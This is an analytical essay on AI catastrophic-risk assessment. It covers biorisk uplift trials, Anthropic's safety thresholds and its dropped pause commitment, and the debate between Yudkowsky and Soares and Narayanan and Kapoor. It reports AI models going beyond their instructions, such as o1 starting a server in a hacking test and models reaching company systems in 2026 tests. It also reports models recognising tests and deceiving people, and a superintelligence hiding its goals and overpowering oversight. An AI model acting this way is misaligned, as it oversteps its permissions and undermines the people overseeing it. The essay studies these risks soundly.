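Both companies relied on written questions, plans and simulated tasks. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether such tests show that amateurs could develop a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came closer to an answer by testing novices in a real laboratory.

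Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

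The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 300 people in each group.

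Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

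The trial therefore gives a loose upper bound on how much these models helped an average novice. It is some evidence that Opus 4 did not need its extra protections, but it does not show that the model was far below the threshold. A catastrophe might also depend on one unusually able and persistent person, and an average does not show how much the models would help someone like that.

The result is even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the sixth week, and developers had released newer models by the time the study appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because people will get better at using AI and have better tools. But the trial was easier than the real task in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

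### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if a model needed ASL-3 protections that the company could not provide. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to *Section 2* of an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, the company now puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on the model's overall risk, and it now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models.

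Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing them did not show the risk was high. The mixed results for Opus 4 and the wide interval in the novice trial support this second point.

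The first reason is harder to assess because it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which any company can believe about itself. If they all reason this way, none of them will stop. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment.

Some critics had seen signs of this earlier. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted that Anthropic had already removed a promise to plan its finances for a possible pause. Clear thresholds also let outsiders tell whether a company has kept its word, which is much harder when the company promises only to weigh the overall risk. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic itself had warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important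 threshold.

### The biology judgements of 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

*CB Threat Models*, from an online summary, records that in April 2026 Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. In June, the company also treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic nonetheless found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without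 safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over the threshold because it could not show that the model was far enough below it. In 2026, however, it treated Mythos 5 as under the CB-2 threshold even though it was much less sure than before. The practical difference may be small, because the company added protections anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that many decisions now fall into this uncertain range, and proposes warning levels between the two thresholds.

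Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passes queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Precaution hinders legitimate scientists, and a developer that doesn't know how large the danger is can't easily tell how much of that hindrance is justified.

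In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept biological safeguards on the public version. The outside critique *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urged the company to run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. Its authors knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored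 more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed that judgment, and doubts that the company's method would catch a sudden advance beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

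### Safety margins in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires a safety margin. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to define an acceptable level for each major risk, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable after allowing for the margin.

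The margin has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out its full ability, and people may find ways around the safeguards. Suppose a company fears an uplift of 5. It thinks that better tools could later raise the model's uplift by 30%, and that its tests may have missed another 40%. Leaving aside the safeguards, it should then act when the measured uplift reaches

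5 ÷ (1.3 × 1.4) ≈ 2.7

This is close to the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic used for Opus 4, but the two percentages are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. The code does not set the size of the margin, so each company has to justify its own figure.

### Unforeseen threats and total risk

A margin applies to a danger the company has already identified. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks in an essay published in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They objected that the companies list ways a model could cause harm and guard against each, but make little or no allowance for any they have missed.

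One example from Collman and colleagues is an AI that is extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic said in its framework that it did not understand this ability well enough to include it in its commitments. Yet it also promised to make a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding of a danger is not a reason to think it is small.

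They also complain that none of the frameworks describes how to estimate the total risk. They want each company to publish that estimate, how often its tests miss a dangerous ability, how reliable its safeguards are, how much risk it will accept, and how it arrived at each number. They think continued development is very likely to end in human extinction, but they point out that the argument does not depend on this.

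Companies could reply that such numbers would be falsely precise. The *Reactor Safety Study* had failure records for pumps and valves, and the US nuclear regulator still withdrew its support for the overall figure. An AI company has no comparable records, and its estimate for threats that nobody has imagined would be a guess. The company's board might find "one in 10,000" more reassuring than the evidence justifies, and a competitor could publish a smaller number.

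Collman and colleagues answer a weaker version of this objection, that people would dispute the numbers. They say that this is the point of publishing them, and that an honest estimate would show high uncertainty where understanding is poor. For instance, a company might put the chance that its tests missed a dangerous ability between 1% and 30%, and the chance of catastrophe in that case between one in 10,000 and one in 10. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives

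0.01 × 0.0001 = one in a million

0.3 × 0.1 = 3 in 100

This range would not settle whether the company should go ahead, but it would show that calling the risk "low" depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. False precision is therefore a strong objection to a single figure but a much weaker one to a range. Companies could also publish some figures they can measure now, such as how much of their traffic the classifiers check. Measuring that might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's safeguards sooner.

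Companies have since answered parts of that criticism. The European code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, although they may do so in words. It also requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which partly addresses the example of persuasion. OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent still has the limit that Collman and colleagues describe. The company claims that, with its safeguards, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". That claim does not cover pathways its experts did not think of.

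Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also claims explicitly that its list of misalignment threats is adequate, so reviewers can challenge that claim. One section describes how the argument might fail, for example if abilities change suddenly as models grow. However, the report's headline ratings are words such as "low", and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the three threats it covers are not an exhaustive list. The ratings therefore do not provide an estimate of total risk.

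The reports give outsiders a specific argument to check. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support it.

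## Whether poor understanding is itself evidence of danger

METR's finding was about the quality of Anthropic's argument, not about how dangerous its models are. People arguing about AI often blur this distinction and move between two inferences:

- Nobody understands this system well, so nobody can exclude a catastrophe.
- Nobody understands this system well, so a catastrophe is likely.

If people understand a technology poorly, they can't rule out a catastrophic failure unless something else, such as a blast wall, limits the harm. But poor understanding alone doesn't show that such a failure is likely. Someone who has no idea how a lottery machine works can't rule out winning, but their ignorance gives them no reason to expect a win.

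### From "possible" to "likely"

To conclude that a catastrophe is likely, people need three more premises. One is that a large share of the possible outcomes are harmful. This proves little by itself. Nearly every way of joining a car's parts produces something that won't drive, yet nearly all new cars drive, because factories don't assemble them at random.

People therefore also need a reason to think that something pushes the system towards harm, or at least that nothing steers it away. A strong push can make harm likely even when few of the possible outcomes are harmful. For example, water presses on the whole face of a dam, so it will get through a single crack even if 99.99% of the face is sound.

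The remaining premise is that nobody can correct the error in time. Most cars would leave the road within seconds if their drivers let go of the wheel, but drivers usually keep them on it by constantly making small corrections.

### The case that catastrophe is likely

The best-known argument that catastrophe is likely is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all of humanity together, not today's models. They claim that if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They give reasons for each of the three premises rather than arguing from ignorance alone.

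AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect harmful goals to be the norm. Training rewards a model's behaviour and shapes its goals only indirectly. Evolution similarly favoured people who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. A model that learned to win people's approval might likewise have a goal that produces approved behaviour during training but not later. Yudkowsky and Soares think very few of the goals that could emerge this way are compatible with human flourishing.

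They also think that most goals would push a superintelligence into conflict with people. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their reasons include that people use up resources it needs and might train a rival. It wouldn't have to be hostile, much as people who clear orangutans' forests mostly want the land. As early evidence of persistence, the book describes a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into several servers, one of which the programmers had failed to start. The model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task. This is good evidence that models can persist at tasks people give them, but weak evidence that they will develop harmful goals of their own.

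Developers can correct errors in their methods only while testing them on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. The methods then have to work the first time on AI that could. Yudkowsky and Soares support this point with comparisons from engineering.

One is the first nuclear reactor, which they describe in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the book's online supplement. Enrico Fermi's team built it in 1942 under the stands of a university stadium in Chicago, with few of the safety measures that people would now expect. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes more than one further split on average, the reaction grows. Fermi raised this average to 1.0006, and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes:

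2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000 times the starting level

The reaction grew this slowly only because about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, some by many seconds. If each fission causes more than about 1.0065 further fissions on average, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons. At 1.02, with each generation of neutrons taking about a thousandth of a second, it would have doubled roughly every twentieth of a second, too fast for anyone to stop it by hand.

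Fermi knew where the limit was and stayed below it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows where the comparable limit for AI lies, and that this should make people more worried. But their argument also relies on some knowledge. In a dialogue they wrote to illustrate it, a scientist who doesn't understand the reactor still fears an explosion, because the bricks visibly heat up when people bring them together, and self-reinforcing processes like this often get out of control. Without that observation, not knowing where the limit is would not be evidence that there is one. The essay *The Problem* proposes a comparable process for AI, in which AI systems improve themselves and so get better at doing it.

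Space probes are a second comparison. Yudkowsky (2026) points out in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates on Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and then exploded. The engineers knew the relevant physics, but they couldn't fully reproduce that flight on Earth.

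The third comparison is with computer security, where, according to *AI safety mindset*, defenders face intelligent adversaries who will look for any flaw. Collman and colleagues write that covering 99% of the possible lines of attack can mean succeeding 1% of the time. If one door in 100 is unlocked, a visitor who tries a single door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who tries every door will always get in. A failure rate from random tests therefore does not measure the risk from an adversary who searches for flaws.

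These comparisons are good evidence that careful people can fail at something they can try only once, but they aren't evidence about which goals training produces. One reader commented that Yudkowsky argues in his essay that AI safety *could* be an incredibly hard problem, which is a much less extreme position than the one he seems to hold.

Barrett and colleagues restate the book's argument as four claims that all have to be true: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it will not be aligned with human survival, it will overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance of all four is 66%. At 50% each, it is 6%, which makes the catastrophe unlikely but far from ruled out. Adler is not certain the book is right, but thinks even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying would be an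 "absolutely outlandish" risk to tolerate.

Barrett and colleagues also suspect that nobody could dismiss every significant objection to the book's argument. If they are right, the case for catastrophe is also incomplete by the standard they apply to safety cases.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends mostly on events that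 nobody can yet observe.

This distinction is useful, but a speculative risk can still be large and important. A 2% chance of impact was reason enough for astronomers to keep watching the asteroid 2024 YR4. They had a validated theory of orbits, so they knew which measurements would show whether it would hit Earth, but nobody has a comparable list of measurements for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that organisations are likely to give a system important responsibilities only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything important. A deceptive system, however, might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models,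 but they treat it as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a system's internals and using other AI to help detect deception.

The testing incidents of 2026 are evidence against part of this argument, because the models reached real companies' systems without anyone deciding they had earned that access. But the harm was limited, and the companies were able to change their procedures afterwards, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to make AI safer.

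Narayanan and Kapoor would put most protection outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email often can't distinguish marketing from phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop a phishing attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences like these would also help against a misaligned AI. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference reduced the advice for policymakers in *AI as Normal Technology* to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

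Someone who accepts much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument could still want better cybersecurity. They would doubt that it could stop a superintelligence, which would look for whatever the defenders had missed.

Critics mostly dispute how much time people will have to respond. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation could fail if people adopt AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. In 2025 they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

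### Anaesthesia

Doctors have used general anaesthesia since the 1840s without fully understanding how it works. The dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy 15-year-old, died under chloroform in the north of England while having a toenail removed. Around 1900 two researchers independently found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. This pattern was useful, but it led many scientists to think that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of cells. Later evidence pointed to proteins in nerve cells instead, and researchers still disagree about how the effects on those proteins produce unconsciousness.

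Anaesthesia still became much safer. A 2012 review in *The Lancet*, led by Daniel Bainbridge, combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million uses of anaesthesia. Deaths due to the anaesthetic alone fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s.

It is harder to say which changes were responsible. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients in 1985. Among relatively healthy patients, they recorded ten major accidents in 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, they would have expected about three accidents in the later period, with roughly a 17% chance of one or none. A Danish trial published in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Staff with the device noticed low oxygen far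 more often, but deaths and overall complications did not clearly differ between the groups.

Anaesthetists also knew more than their lack of a theory of unconsciousness suggests. The most common cause of the Harvard accidents was that nobody noticed a patient was not breathing properly. Doctors understood very well why that kills people, so they knew what to monitor.

### Steam boilers

Understanding why steam boilers failed did not by itself make them safe. Explosions on American steamboats killed about 2,560 people between 1816 and 1848. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments on boilers for the federal government, disproved a popular theory that the water was turning into explosive gas, and recommended regulation. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 but did not set up a serious inspection system until 1852.

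Boilers on land took longer to become safe. In the early 1900s they exploded about 400 times a year in the United States, killing some 300 people annually. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58. The state then introduced strict rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code a few years later. Between 1992 and 2001, the inspectors' national association counted 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels, or about 13 a year. The codes were only part of the reason for the decline, since electric motors also replaced many steam engines and steel improved. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to include steamboats in their list of industries where companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation helped end the practice.

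### What made learning possible

In both cases people could learn from failures because the harm was bounded, they got many more tries, and the failures did not adapt to the tests. A crack in a boiler, for example, does not become harder to find because an inspection is due.

| | Anaesthesia | Steam boilers | Today's AI models | Superintelligence, according to Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
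| Harm from one failure | One patient | Usually a few people, at worst over 1,000 | Limited so far | Everyone |
| Chances to learn | Millions of operations | Many thousands of boilers | Billions of uses | None after the first lethal failure |
| Do failures adapt to tests? | No | No | Sometimes, since models can recognise tests | Yes, if it hides its goals |

History therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor fairly well on today's models, apart from the problem of tests. It is much weaker evidence about systems that could cause unbounded harm, because people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived.

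The remaining question is how much people can learn from weaker AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to study the problem. Yudkowsky answers that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they would be trustworthy with a billion. Both can be right, because safe experiments might teach developers a lot but still not enough. Another commenter points out that the answer also depends on the kind of failure. People might still be able to correct a powerful system that cheats or behaves erratically, but they might not be able to correct one that secretly plans to seize power.

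### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a technology is safe, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers of aircraft and reactors have to show that their systems are safe enough. Collman and colleagues want the same for AI, partly because its developers don't know how much harm it could cause, whereas a bridge collapse won't kill a billion people. They add that an AI system might subvert its own inspection, which a bridge can't do.

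But a rule that nobody may use what they can't explain would be far too strict, since surgeons would still be operating without general anaesthetics. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that limits on AI could deprive defenders of tools for finding security flaws while attackers train their own. A developer can sometimes meet the burden by limiting the possible harm instead of explaining the mechanism, as when a hospital tries a new drug on a few closely monitored patients.

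If critics had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, people might act too late. The precautionary principle is meant to prevent this. Under the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, even precautions, since precautions also carry risks.

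Philosophers who defend the principle reply that it applies only to realistic possibilities, which Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Once a threat meets this requirement, people can demand less evidence when the possible harm is greater. The requirement comes first because, if the size of the harm counted from the start, anyone could block a technology by imagining a terrible enough disaster. Fears that 5G phone networks will cause widespread illness, for example, have no credible scientific basis, so they fail the requirement however great the imagined harm.

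Philosophers have not agreed on how to set this threshold. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson point out that a probability is different from the quality of the evidence for it, and that it is unclear how to combine the two. It is hard to say, for example, whether a 1% risk from a well-tested model is more realistic than a 20% risk from a doubtful one. People face a similar difficulty when they estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if a safety argument were wrong.

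Catastrophic misalignment seems to pass any reasonable threshold. Critics have described a specific way it could happen, and parts of that scenario, such as deception and going beyond instructions, have already appeared in real models. The principle doesn't require a catastrophe to be likely, and this evidence is far from showing that it is.

The precautionary principle does require precautions to be proportionate. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that they should not be worse than the harm they prevent, and should have as few side effects as possible. Isolating a model during tests easily meets this standard. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, which would be far more burdensome and therefore needs a stronger case. Barrett and colleagues observe that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book, argue much more fully that superintelligence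 would be lethal than that a treaty is the best remedy or that countries need it now. Barrett and colleagues also note that countries could later withdraw from a treaty and resume development, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

Under a fair division of the burden of proof, critics would have to identify a credible mechanism of harm, but not show that the harm was likely. The developer would then need evidence that puts an upper bound on the risk from any such mechanism. The developer could gather some of this evidence through limited use if people could survive and correct the system's failures, but would need it before the first use if the system might prevent people from correcting it.
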